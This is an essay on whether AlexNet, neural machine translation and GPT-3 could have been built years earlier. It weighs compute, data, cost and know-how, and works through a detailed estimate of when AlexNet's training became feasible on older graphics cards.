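# Could AlexNet, Neural Translation and GPT-3 Have Been Built Earlier?

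## The three breakthroughs and what "earlier" means

AlexNet, neural machine translation and GPT-3 are advances in artificial intelligence (AI) that arrived between 2012 and 2020. AlexNet is an image-recognition system that three researchers at the University of Toronto used to win a public contest in 2012. Neural machine translation uses a single neural network to translate text, and it displaced an older statistical method between 2014 and 2016. GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it, and OpenAI presented it in 2020. Each advance came suddenly by the standards of its field, and each drew on much older ideas. This raises the question of whether somebody could have built them years earlier, with computers and data that already existed.

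### Networks, training and compute

All three systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Their inputs are numbers that represent the pixels of a picture or the words of a sentence. Each unit in the first layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's outputs. The non-linear step is essential because without it two layers would be equivalent to one, as Koehn shows in *Neural Machine Translation* (2017).

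Training sets the network's weights, also called its parameters. A computer feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, works out which direction to change each parameter to reduce the error, and moves each one slightly in that direction. It repeats this over millions of examples, often going through the whole collection several times.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and a machine's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second (FLOP/s). Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Most of these operations are simple and can run in parallel, which suits the GPU, a chip designed for video game graphics. Researchers later used GPUs to train neural networks.

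### The three cases

AlexNet won a 2012 contest that used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Programs learned from about 1.2 million examples and then had to sort new pictures into 1,000 categories. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of test pictures whose correct label is not among the program's five best guesses. The best entry of 2010 had a top-5 error of 28.2%, and AlexNet's closest rival in 2012 had 26.2%. AlexNet had 15.3%, as Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper. The rival relied on image features that people had designed. AlexNet is a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole picture, and it learned its filters from the examples.

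AlexNet's famous 15.3% error rate comes from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a much larger set of 15 million pictures. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, still eight points lower than the nearest competitor's, and this is the fairer target for judging what an older computer could have done. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that the jump equaled three years of progress at the earlier pace when measured by the raw error rate, four by its logarithm and six by its reciprocal. The contest had run for only two years before AlexNet, so the earlier pace is estimated from very few data points.

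The leading translation method was phrase-based. A program split the sentence into short runs of words, looked up likely translations of each run in tables compiled from past human translations, and assembled the best-scoring combination. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) replaced this method with a pair of LSTMs, neural networks that read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next. One LSTM turned an English sentence into a list of 8,000 numbers, and the other used those numbers to write a French translation word by word. Translations were scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. Five such pairs working together scored 34.8, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based baseline and 37.0 for the best system on the same test.

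Neural systems displaced statistical ones at the field's yearly shared task between 2015 and 2017. Koehn counts one purely neural entry in 2015, which lost to the statistical systems. By his account, neural systems won for almost all language pairs in 2016, and almost all entries were neural in 2017. Human judges agreed with the automatic scores. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017) reports that neural systems were significantly better in eight of the nine language directions where teams had entered them in 2016. Google also built a neural translator for its own service in 2016. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reports that it made 60% fewer errors than the company's phrase-based system on isolated, simple sentences.

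Neural translation has no single breakthrough date. *From Feature to Paradigm* (2018) dates the first competitive systems to 2013 and 2014 and says they matched the best systems in 2015, while Koehn's account puts their clear victory in 2016. The choice of date alone can change any estimate of how late the breakthrough came by two or three years.

Unlike the other two, GPT-3 became famous for tasks it was not trained for. It was trained to predict the next word or part of a word, which it did 300 billion times. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, then gave it new tasks as text, typically 10 to 100 worked examples, such as English sentences with their French translations, followed by an unfinished one for the model to complete. This did not change any of the model's parameters. Until then, researchers usually trained a model further for each task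 on thousands of labelled examples. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 86.4% right with a few examples, against a previous best of 68.0%. But on one set of factual questions it scored 29.9%, while a much smaller model with task-specific training scored 36.6%.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Its predecessor GPT-2 had 1.5 billion and, according to the AI Index (2021), a yearly report from Stanford University, mostly lacked the ability to pick up a task from a few examples. The error in predicting text, by contrast, fell smoothly as Brown and colleagues added compute, following almost the same curve as in smaller models. Both GPT models are Transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A Transformer relates all positions of a text to one another in parallel, whereas an LSTM cannot start on the twentieth word before it has finished the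 nineteenth. A Transformer therefore makes much fuller use of a GPU during training.

### Overhang

The term "overhang" describes the possibility that such systems could have come sooner. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a post prompted by GPT-3, Andy Jones (2020) defines it as the situation in which "you have had the ability to build transformative AI for quite some time" but have not done so because nobody has realised that it is possible. When somebody does realise, the system turns out far more capable than anyone expected.

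Other writers use "overhang" differently. In AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, it means that enough machines exist to run many copies of a powerful system as soon as somebody has written the software. That definition covers the computing needed to run a system but not to train it. *Taboo compute overhang*, a LessWrong post, reports several different definitions from the writer's friends and recommends defining the term every time or avoiding it. For past breakthroughs, a modest version of Jones's idea is enough. An overhang is a state in which the computers and data needed for a much better system already exist but nobody is using them to build it.

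Hardware, data and methods can each lie idle separately, and only some combinations amount to an overhang. ImageNet was idle data. It was released in 2009 and drew little attention for the first couple of years, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. In translation, the methods were idle. Koehn finds two designs from 1997 strikingly similar to the neural translators of twenty years later, but he adds that they demanded far more computing power than was available at the time, and that nobody trained them on enough text to get beyond toy examples. If he is right, there was no overhang in 1997, even though a good idea sat unused. An example of idle hardware is BlueGene/L, the fastest computer in the world from 2004 to 2008, which belonged to an American nuclear weapons laboratory that used it for weapons work.

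### Whose budget, and whose knowledge

Whether someone could have built AlexNet earlier depends first on who they were and how much they could spend. Krizhevsky and colleagues used two gaming graphics cards, which a student can buy. GPT-3 took about $5 million of computing on Jones's estimate, which a company laboratory can afford. The BlueGene/L supercomputer cost $290 million, an amount that calls for a government budget.

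If we ignore cost, we reach absurd conclusions, such as that GPT-4 came eleven years late. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* estimates the largest training run that the 2012 graphics cards behind AlexNet could have supported with no limit on spending. They could have performed 10^26 FLOP in three months, enough to train a model as large as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. That would have taken 16 million cards, which alone would have cost about $5 billion. Some of the card's specifications in the simulation are guesses.

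A claim that a system could have been built earlier must also specify what knowledge it assumes. *Taboo compute overhang* points out that with arbitrarily good methods, one could train a human-level system on very little hardware, so saying the hardware "was there" means little without saying which methods go with it. At least three different pasts are worth considering.

In the money-only counterfactual, researchers in the past have a larger budget but only the knowledge of their time. If a language laboratory had received $290 million in 2005, its staff might well not have spent it on one enormous neural network. The blogger dynomight, writing about GPT-2, thinks that researchers around 2000 did not really know how to improve language models, what better ones would cost or how good they would be.

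In the known-to-work counterfactual, people in the past also know that a given approach succeeds at a given scale, but they have no instructions. Dynomight imagines a Roman finding a chest of gold in Carthage with a label saying there is plenty more on an island somewhere in the Atlantic. The Romans were poor shipbuilders and had no reason to cross an ocean, but the label would have given them one. In the AI version, a civilisation collapses, regains the technology of 2005 and remembers a single fact about language models: training a statistical model on huge amounts of text with 10^21 FLOP can produce something that writes usefully. Dynomight calls the outcome debatable but guesses that these people would build such a model sooner than we did.

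The full-recipe counterfactual assumes that researchers in the past had the complete later method. This can help much more than just knowing that something works, because recipes contain details that are easy to use but may take years to find. Sutskever and colleagues discovered that their network translated much better if they fed it the English sentence backwards. This raised a single network's BLEU score from 25.9 to 30.6, and they said they could not completely explain why. A team that had the same machines and was sure that LSTMs could translate would still have had to stumble on this trick or another as good. Its failed attempts would also have used compute, so the compute for the final run understates what the team would have needed.

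### Dating a breakthrough

The feasibility date is the earliest year in which the compute and data needed for a breakthrough were available within a stated budget, given a stated level of knowledge. The delay is the number of years between that date and the breakthrough.

1. Take the training compute C and the training data of the real run.
2. State a budget B and the longest running time T that anyone would put up with.
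3. Find the first year in which the budget could supply the compute, that is, in which C ≤ (B / p) × r × u × T. Here p is the price of one chip in that year, r its top speed in FLOP/s, and u the fraction of top speed that training achieves in practice. Find also the first year in which the data existed. The later of the two years is the feasibility date.
4. Ask what else was missing.

Dynomight's analysis of GPT-2 is a simple first example. Training GPT-2 took roughly 10^21 FLOP. By November 2005 BlueGene/L could do 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so at its full rated speed it would have needed about 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days. At a third of that speed, training would have taken four months, which hardly changes the estimated year. GPT-2 came out in 2019, so a team with a state's budget and the full recipe could have built it about fourteen years earlier, provided that the data existed. But that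 is uncertain, and a reader of the post doubts that anyone could have collected GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of web text, from over eight million documents, in 2005.

The compute figure is uncertain. The four estimates that dynomight lists run from 1.9 × 10^20 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a factor of thirteen. BlueGene/L would have needed eight days for the lowest estimate and fifteen weeks for the highest. For a buyer with a smaller, fixed budget, the choice of estimate changes the feasibility date. If the price of computing halves every two years, a factor of thirteen shifts that date by more than seven years, and a budget a thousand times larger brings it forward by twenty. Two people who agree on every measurement can therefore still disagree by decades if one assumes a graduate student's budget and the other a government's.

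In the fourth step, Dynomight grants that in 2005 nobody had the Transformer or several of the techniques that make large networks trainable, and that the owners of BlueGene/L cared about nuclear weapons. But Dynomight objects that this doesn't explain why nobody had invented the methods by then, or why nobody was building supercomputers for language.

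## Three accounts of why they came when they did

Dynomight's question has at least three serious answers. One is that usable computers and data were available, but nobody was willing to take the risk of using them. Another is that computing had to become cheap before researchers could find and test the ideas. A third is that researchers lacked know-how, so a bigger computer would have helped them little. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, and some argue for two in the same essay.

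### Resources lay unused

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay Gwern Branwen wrote after GPT-3 appeared, makes the boldest case for idle resources. It argues that neural networks become more capable mainly when people make them larger and train them on more data with more compute. If that is right, GPT-3 needed no great invention. Its design dated from early 2018, and its training text would fit on a laptop. OpenAI's rival DeepMind, owned by Google, had already used about half as much compute as GPT-3 needed, by OpenAI's estimate, to train AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that plays the board game Go.

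Gwern thinks that recurrent networks, the older family that includes the LSTM, would probably have worked too, although they would have cost much more to train and been harder to spread over many machines. The project needed "more compute & data than anyone was willing to risk on it" until a few believers got hold of a few million dollars of computing. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, gives a similar account in a remark that Gwern quotes. He says that the ideas already existed, but the field lacked labelled data, compute and, once it had those, conviction.

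Gwern also puts the argument as an inequality: this kind of research requires resources × fanaticism < a constant. Gwern says the constant seems to be very small, which is why the price of computing had to fall to about $1,000 before any researcher was fanatical enough to try a convolutional network and create AlexNet. Countless companies could have done it years or even decades earlier.

A reader objected that the sign looks reversed. Resources and fanaticism both help, so a project should go ahead when their product exceeds a high constant. The reader is right about the formula as written, but the claim holds if "resources" means the price of an attempt. Let P be the price, F the conviction of the keenest researchers, and k the amount of money people will stake per unit of conviction. Somebody makes the attempt when P ≤ k × F, so a small k means that people will stake very little on an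 unproven idea. The reader's version makes the same prediction, because a fixed budget buys more compute as P falls. In both versions, conviction can substitute for cheap hardware, so a field that will stake $10,000 instead of $1,000 makes its attempt years sooner.

The inequality is hard to test because nobody can measure F on its own. Gwern infers the low stake from the date of AlexNet and then uses the low stake to explain the date. Eight years later, OpenAI spent about $5 million on GPT-3, five thousand times the AlexNet stake, so conviction must have risen enormously. Another reader suggested that this was because it is hard to be fanatical when you have no results. If so, conviction came from earlier successes, which needed computing that somebody could afford.

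A programmer who goes by dbrll also believes that the hardware was there, but thinks people lacked the ideas to use it. Gwern, by contrast, thinks they had a good enough method, or could easily have had one, and would not bet on it. In *ATTN/11*, dbrll describes training a tiny Transformer on a PDP-11, a minicomputer line that dates from 1970. This is evidence only about the full-recipe counterfactual, since dbrll knew in advance that the Transformer works and chose a task that suits it.

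### Cheap computing came first

Long before any of the three breakthroughs, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI programs improve as fast as researchers get access to faster machines. His main evidence is that the machine behind a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) between 1960 and 1990, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful. In the 1950s, the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day, which already ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS.

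Funders lost their enthusiasm while the number of research groups grew, so the field used advances in hardware to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A 1-MIPS computer cost a few million dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 a few years later and $1,000 in 1990. After that, researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper, and the speed of their machines rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec points out that machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive cross-country in the same years.

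He also has something like a control group in computer chess. Because chess had glamour, manufacturers lent chess programmers their best machines throughout the freeze, and the programs improved steadily until one beat the world champion in 1997.

Moravec's account of how hardware changes methods is more useful here. At 1 MIPS, carefully handwritten programs give the best results. At around 100 MIPS, a program can test so many hypotheses, with so many adjustable parameters, that learning sets the parameters better than an overburdened programmer can. For example, the good text-reading programs of the late 1980s relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. AlexNet brought the same change to photographs fourteen years after Moravec described it.

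Faster machines existed during the freeze. By Moravec's figures, the supercomputers of 1990 ran about a thousand times faster than an AI researcher's computer. He thinks nobody would have used them for AI, because anyone who wanted human-like work done could hire a human for less, whereas physicists had no cheaper substitute for a supercomputer. He writes that AI research "must wait for the power to become more affordable."

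The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, argued that if computing power sets the pace, one could speed up AI by firing most of the researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. He also suspected a selection effect, since Moravec had drawn his examples from chess, vision and speech, where hardware was most likely to matter. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed limited by computing power.

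Moravec replied that giving all the equipment to 1% of the sites would have given each of them a hundred times the power, an advantage of about seven years. In a small model he then built, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations get hardware fit for human-level AI in year 20, and ten researchers with a supercomputer each get it in year 14. But he doubted that the ten would succeed, because ten people cannot do enough trial and error. Many contributions depend on luck, he wrote, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets." This is a large concession, because a single rich laboratory with BlueGene/L in 2005 would have been in much the same position as his ten researchers.

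In his reply to Hanson, Moravec also warns against counting idle machines. The Connection Machine, a parallel computer with thousands of small processors, did reach a handful of AI laboratories. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of fitting a robot-mapping program onto one with 4,096 processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, while his desktop computer gave 20.

Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson bring the argument up to the present in MIT FutureTech's 2026 essay *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* They infer from the age of the ideas that these were ahead of what the hardware and data could support. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that statistics could predict the next piece of an English text from the words before it. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an artificial neuron, in 1957 and was discussing deep networks by 1962.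 Several people found early versions of backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to adjust each parameter, well before it came into general use in the mid-1980s.

They also claim that "algorithms and data are downstream of compute." With more computing, earlier researchers would have got impressive results, which would have shown them which directions were promising and attracted people and money. Researchers might then have found the missing algorithms sooner. Large text collections depend on hardware too. The web needed a huge population with cheap computers, and scanning a library needs text-recognition software, which is itself a form of AI.

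Brown and Fogelson show how tight the limit was by estimating what one modern training run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost on the machines of different periods, setting aside the need for new algorithms and data. The run would have cost about 9 × 10^21 of today's dollars on ENIAC, the US Army's 1946 computer, or 70 million times the world's current annual output. It would have cost $12 billion on Titan, the largest supercomputer of 2012, and costs about $105 million on the chips of 2026. By these estimates, computing became roughly 700 billion times cheaper between 1946 and 2012 (the essay says 719 trillion, apparently an error by a factor of a thousand) and another 114 times cheaper by 2026.

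So Shannon had no chance, but his case is weak evidence about a delay of five or ten years. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/300 of the compute for the run in the example. At MIT FutureTech's price per FLOP for Titan, that would have cost about $38 million in 2012, and the job would have occupied the whole machine for a year and a half. A large technology company could have paid that, though a university could not, and Gwern complains that no such company would take the risk.

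Dynomight explains this reluctance without blaming it on a lack of nerve. As compute got cheaper, people could run more experiments with more demanding language models. Some of the experiments looked promising, which drew in more people with more ideas. Their work improved the results and attracted still more researchers and money. Cheaper compute therefore sped up the research that led to the project, as well as lowering the project's price.

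Dynomight contrasts this with the moon landing. In 1961 the United States already knew the physics of getting a spacecraft to the moon and the conditions people would need to survive in it, so the government could justify a huge investment in a distant goal. Nobody could plan a route to a good language model in the same way. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls once hoping for a project on the scale of the Apollo programme. In 1974 he worked out that such an effort could link a million of Intel's new single-chip computers within about ten years, for a few billion dollars. The algorithms would then have evolved on the growing machine. By the end of the decade he had accepted that nobody would pay for it.

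Dynomight's rebuilt civilisation, which remembers one fact about language models, is a way to separate the parts of the loop. Its researchers have no better machines or methods than ours had in 2005, but they know that 10^21 FLOP is enough, so they don't need a string of encouraging results to justify each larger purchase. If they would succeed sooner than we did, as Dynomight guesses, then part of what cheap hardware contributed in real history was confidence. Gwern quotes a similar point that the mathematician Norbert Wiener made about the atomic bomb, that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is some 50% of the way to it. But nobody can run Dynomight's experiment, and Wiener's 50% is a figure of speech, so the rest of the work might take five years or thirty.

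### Know-how was missing

Andrej Karpathy began his career close to Hinton's group in Toronto, where AlexNet was developed, and later joined OpenAI early on. In a passage reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024) on his blog, Karpathy recalls that in about 2011 the field seemed to lack algorithms above all. If someone had offered him a computer ten times bigger, "I'm not sure what I would have even used it for." GPT-3 changed his mind because training a bigger model would improve its performance on a wide range of practical tasks. He would now know exactly how to use ten times the computing power, and would ask for more.

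If prices halve every two years, a tenfold larger budget would have given a researcher in 2011 a computer they could not otherwise have afforded until 2017 or 2018. But a researcher who could think of no use for that computer would not have built GPT-3 on it, so a larger budget alone might have achieved very little.

But other people did have a use for it, and AlexNet was about a year away. Sutskever told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that in about 2010 or 2011 he connected two facts and realised that he and his colleagues could train large networks. The know-how seems to have existed by 2011, but very few people had it. Both men were speaking years later, knowing how things had turned out, so neither memory is strong evidence of what the field as a whole could have done.

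The case for missing know-how is stronger for earlier years, and Gwern largely accepts it. Gwern says there were certainly no general algorithms in 2004 that one could just throw compute at. Gwern writes of the period since 2010, in the same essay, "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come," which fits Brown and Fogelson's account. Gwern's charge of timidity therefore applies best to the last few years before GPT-3, when the methods existed and money was the only major thing still missing.

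The belief that progress in AI depends on new ideas is much older than deep learning. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser in the early 1970s, wrote that existing computers were sufficient for human-level intelligence. As Moravec tells it, McCarthy thought the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec was trying to make a computer see in stereo at the time and found it far too weak even for that. AlexNet's two graphics cards were roughly a million times faster than the computers McCarthy thought sufficient, which counts against his view. His opinion may still have delayed progress. In the exchange with Hanson, Moravec says that McCarthy and others passed on the attitude that AI did not need more powerful computers to generations of students. He calls this a minor reason why the field never had them,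 and lack of money the major one.

Karpathy thinks that algorithms, data, hardware and software all have to improve together and that none of them is far ahead in importance. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that he drew this conclusion from rebuilding a digit-reading network that Yann LeCun had trained in 1989. Adding 33 years' worth of better algorithms halved the network's error. To reduce it further, Karpathy had to use ten times as much training data and train for much longer. One small network is weak evidence for so general a conclusion, but it is some evidence against the view that a single missing ingredient held the field back.

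### Where they disagree

Four questions divide these people. The answers need not be the same for image recognition, translation and GPT-3.

1. Did enough compute and data exist? Gwern and dbrll think the hardware was there years before anyone used it. Moravec, Brown and Fogelson think that for most of the history of AI it was not, at least at a price that AI researchers could pay. Much of this is a disagreement about budgets. Data is harder to judge, because we have to guess what a determined team could have collected.

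2. Would the methods of the time have worked at a larger scale? Gwern's remark about recurrent networks matters a great deal here. If it is true, a company could have had something like GPT-3 without waiting for the Transformer. Researchers can test this by training old designs with modern amounts of compute. If the old designs stall, a bigger budget would have bought an expensive failure. If they work but need a hundred times the compute, that still costs about thirteen years at a fixed budget when prices halve every two years.

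3. Could anyone have found the ideas without the later machines? Dynomight, Brown and Fogelson think cheap hardware brought the ideas forward. dbrll's PDP-11 cannot settle this, since running a known design takes much less computing than searching for an unknown one. Sutskever's testimony points both ways. He told Patel in 2025 that people in the 1990s had pretty good ideas, but that their computers allowed only very small demonstrations, which convinced no one. He also pointed out how little hardware AlexNet had needed, and said that no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs. Patel answered that the Transformer became the standard only as people validated it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. So it may take few machines to find an idea and many more to persuade others that it is worth pursuing.

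4. Were belief and money the last obstacle? Gwern thinks so in the case of GPT-3. For the decades before 1990, Moravec blames money much more than belief. If Dynomight is right about the feedback loop, the two are hard to separate, since researchers and investors come to believe in a method when they see it work. The most telling cases would be people who had both the conviction and the budget early on. If they tried and failed, something else was missing. If there were no such people, we know why nobody built the system, but we still don't know whether an attempt would have succeeded.

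## How much earlier could AlexNet have been trained?

The earliest feasible date is easier to estimate for AlexNet than for the other two breakthroughs. Its hardware cost little more than a thousand dollars, and its creators described the training run in enough detail for anyone to work out how much computation it took.

### What the real run took

Krizhevsky and colleagues passed the 1.2 million training pictures through their network about 90 times, which took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards. They also list the size of every layer, so we can count the operations. For one picture, the five layers of sliding filters need about 666 million multiplications, each paired with an addition. The last three layers, which connect every unit to every unit of the layer before, need another 59 million. Each pair counts as two FLOP. Training costs about three times as much as simply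 running the network, because the computer must also work out how to change each parameter. The training compute is therefore

725 million × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP.

The *Dive into Deep Learning* chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* gets 6.5 × 10^17 by the same method, but for a version in which each filter takes input from all the filters in the previous layer. The original network was split between two graphics cards and lacked many of those connections, so the lower figure fits it better. GPT-3 needed more than half a million times as much computation.

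A GTX 580 performs at most 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s, according to Epoch AI. Two of them could have done about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP in five and a half days, so the run achieved roughly 31% of the cards' theoretical maximum.

The GTX 580 went on sale on 9 November 2010 at an official price of $499 (TechSpot, *Nvidia GeForce GTX 580*), though shops were charging $550 to $590 that day (Legit Reviews, *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 580 GF110 Fermi Video Card Review*, 2010). Those cards had 1.5 GB of memory. AlexNet used two cards with 3 GB, and the manufacturer Palit announced a 3 GB version in January 2011 (bit-tech, *Expand your gaming experience to extremity with Palit GTX 580 3GB*, 2011). The only surviving price seems to be a $628 pre-order that a user posted on a forum (Widescreen Gaming Forum, *3GB 580 On the way*, 2011). At that price, two cards cost about $1,250. A student could have bought the exact hardware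 in the first half of 2011, more than a year before the contest of autumn 2012.

### The same run on older cards

Graphics cards from 2006 to 2008 were slower than their advertising suggests. Each processor on a card can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, but Nvidia counted a second multiplication in its advertised speeds. AnandTech reports that this extra multiplication rarely worked as promised on the 2006 design. The Register (2007) repeated Nvidia's figure of 518 billion FLOP/s for the Tesla C870 card, but the peak without the extra multiplication was about 346 billion.

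The table leaves out the extra operation and assumes that every card reaches 31% of its peak, as the GTX 580s did. The figures for gaming cards come from TechPowerUp's *GeForce 8800 GTX*, AskGeek's *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 280 videocard review*, Hardware Secrets' *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 580 Video Card Review* and The Tech Report. Tesla cards, which Nvidia sold for scientific work, are similar to the gaming cards but have more memory and no display output. The C1060's memory figure comes from NVIDIA (2008), and both Tesla prices come from Tom's Hardware's *Second-gen Tesla Packs More Memory, Bandwidth, Processing Horsepower*.

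| Card | On sale | Price of one | Peak speed (billion FLOP/s) | Memory | Days on two cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce 8800 GTX | 2006 | $599 | 346 | 0.77 GB | 23–27 |
| Tesla C870 | 2007 | about $1,500 | 346 | 1.5 GB | 23–27 |
| GeForce GTX 280 | June 2008 | $649 | 622 | 1 GB | 13–15 |
| Tesla C1060 | August 2008 | $1,699 | about 622 | 4 GB | 13–15 |
| GeForce GTX 480 | 2010 | $450–510 | 1,345 | 1.5 GB | 6–7 |
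| GeForce GTX 580 | early 2011 (3 GB) | about $628 | 1,581 | 3 GB | 5–6 |

Peak speed is only a rough guide to training time, because the cards' designs also changed. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, a Swiss team, report in *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* that their program ran two to three times faster on a GTX 480 than on a GTX 285, a close relative of the GTX 280. The table implies a factor of 2.2, so two to three weeks is a fair estimate of the training time on the 2008 cards. Nobody seems to have made a similar measurement for the 2006 cards, but two of them would probably have needed at least a month.

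A month is not long to wait for a result like AlexNet's. Memory is the more serious problem. Krizhevsky and colleagues say the size of their network was limited by memory and by how long they were willing to train it. By a rough count, training needed about 1.4 GB, not including working space. The 60 million parameters take up 240 MB, and training stores two more numbers for each, the latest correction and a running average of past ones, which brings the total for parameters to 720 MB. The program handled 128 pictures at a time. Storing the outputs of 650,000 units for each picture takes 330 MB, and the corresponding errors take another 330 MB.

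Two 8800 GTX cards have 1.5 GB of memory, which is almost certainly too little. Two GTX 280s have 2 GB, which might have been enough, especially if the network trained on fewer images at a time. Two C1060s cost about $3,400 together and have 8 GB, more than the cards used to train AlexNet. *NVIDIA Tesla 10 series GPU computing processors launched* (De Maesschalck, 2008) gives their shipping date as August 2008. By the end of that year, Nvidia was promoting a preassembled desktop "personal supercomputer" with up to four of these cards (*NVIDIA Delivers the Personal Supercomputer*, Digital Engineering).

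A smaller network would also have been good enough. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a version with half as many filters in most layers on a single card. It took slightly longer to train than the full network on two cards, and its top-5 error was only 1.2 percentage points higher. That puts its error on the 2010 test pictures at about 18%, against 25.7% for the best method anyone else had published. One C1060, at $1,699, would have had ample memory for the smaller network.

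A government could have afforded the hardware much earlier. In November 2005, the BlueGene/L supercomputer could have done all of AlexNet's training arithmetic in 28 minutes at its full rated speed. Even at 1% of that speed, training would have taken about two days.

### When the photographs existed

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li conceived of ImageNet in 2006, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), an article by a historian at the Computer History Museum. She began work on it after moving to Princeton in January 2007. Her earlier collection, Caltech 101, had 9,000 pictures, which she checked herself over a few months. For ImageNet, she took about 22,000 names of countable things from WordNet, a database of English words. She planned to search the web for candidate pictures of each and have people check them.

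According to Understanding AI, Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years for this. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cut the time to two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million pictures in the final collection. Li published it in 2009. For the first contest, in 2010, she reduced it to 1,000 categories and 1.4 million pictures, 1.2 million of them for training.

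Data suitable for training AlexNet existed by the autumn of 2009 at the latest, so the network did not depend on the contest. Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained a slightly deeper network on the autumn 2009 version of ImageNet, which had 8.9 million images in 10,184 categories. They used half the images for training and half for testing. The deeper network's top-5 error was 40.9%, against 60.9% for the best published result.

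A laboratory with $3,400 to spend could have bought the necessary hardware in August 2008, but the training images weren't available until about a year later. The data therefore determined the earliest feasible date. The hardware would have arrived after the data only if we require 3 GB gaming cards, which came out in 2011. A laboratory with a supercomputer would have waited four years for the data.

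A team that knew exactly what it wanted could plausibly have collected an equivalent set of pictures by the end of 2006, since Mechanical Turk opened in 2005. AlexNet's 1.2 million pictures are about a twelfth of ImageNet. At the pace of Li's project, Mechanical Turk workers would have labelled that many in two months, and the undergraduates would have needed a year and a half. These figures assume that the work shrinks in proportion to the number of pictures, and they leave out the time it took to design the process.

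There are two reasons to be cautious about such an early date. First, the contest needs roughly 1,000 good pictures in each of 1,000 categories, and the web had fewer photographs to choose from in 2006. A smaller set would have hurt AlexNet's performance, because even with 1.2 million pictures it had trouble with overfitting, or memorising its training examples instead of learning what they have in common. Second, nobody before Li had a use for such a collection. Most labelled sets contained tens of thousands of pictures, which suited the methods of the time.

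### Programming a graphics card

If an image dataset had been ready by 2006, the bottleneck would have been software. Graphics cards were built to draw triangles, so programmers had to express any other calculation as a drawing job.

A few people ran neural networks on GPUs in the mid-2000s. Schmidhuber (2021) lists two early attempts. In 2004 Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung made an ordinary neural network run 20 times faster on a GPU, and in 2006 Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard at Microsoft made a shallow convolutional network run four times faster. In 2005 Dave Steinkraus, Simard and Ian Buck also reported a threefold speedup for a two-layer network. These speedups are hard to compare because each depends on the processor and program used as the baseline.

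Speedups of three or four times would not have been enough for AlexNet. Dive into Deep Learning estimates that training it would take well over a month on an ordinary 2012 processor, assuming a program that makes good use of the chip. Real programs were much slower. Cireşan and colleagues found that their largest networks were more than 60 times slower on a processor than on a GPU. At that ratio, AlexNet's 11 GPU-days of training would take almost two years on a processor. A fourfold speedup would still leave six months for a single attempt, and the processors of 2006 were even slower.

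Nvidia changed this with CUDA, a system that lets people write ordinary programs for a graphics card. The company announced it in late 2006, and Hsu dates its release to 2007. Buck, who was involved in the 2005 attempt, had joined Nvidia and helped create CUDA. Very few people used it at first. In June 2008, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 260/280 Review* reported CUDA's first three concrete applications.

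Neural networks followed within about two years. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford reported that a GPU trained large networks up to 70 times faster than a dual-core processor. This cut the training time for one network with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day. That network had more parameters than AlexNet, but it was a different type and learned from unlabelled data. In the same year Hinton's group used CUDA to train a speech recogniser. Hinton was so impressed that he told a conference of about a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards.

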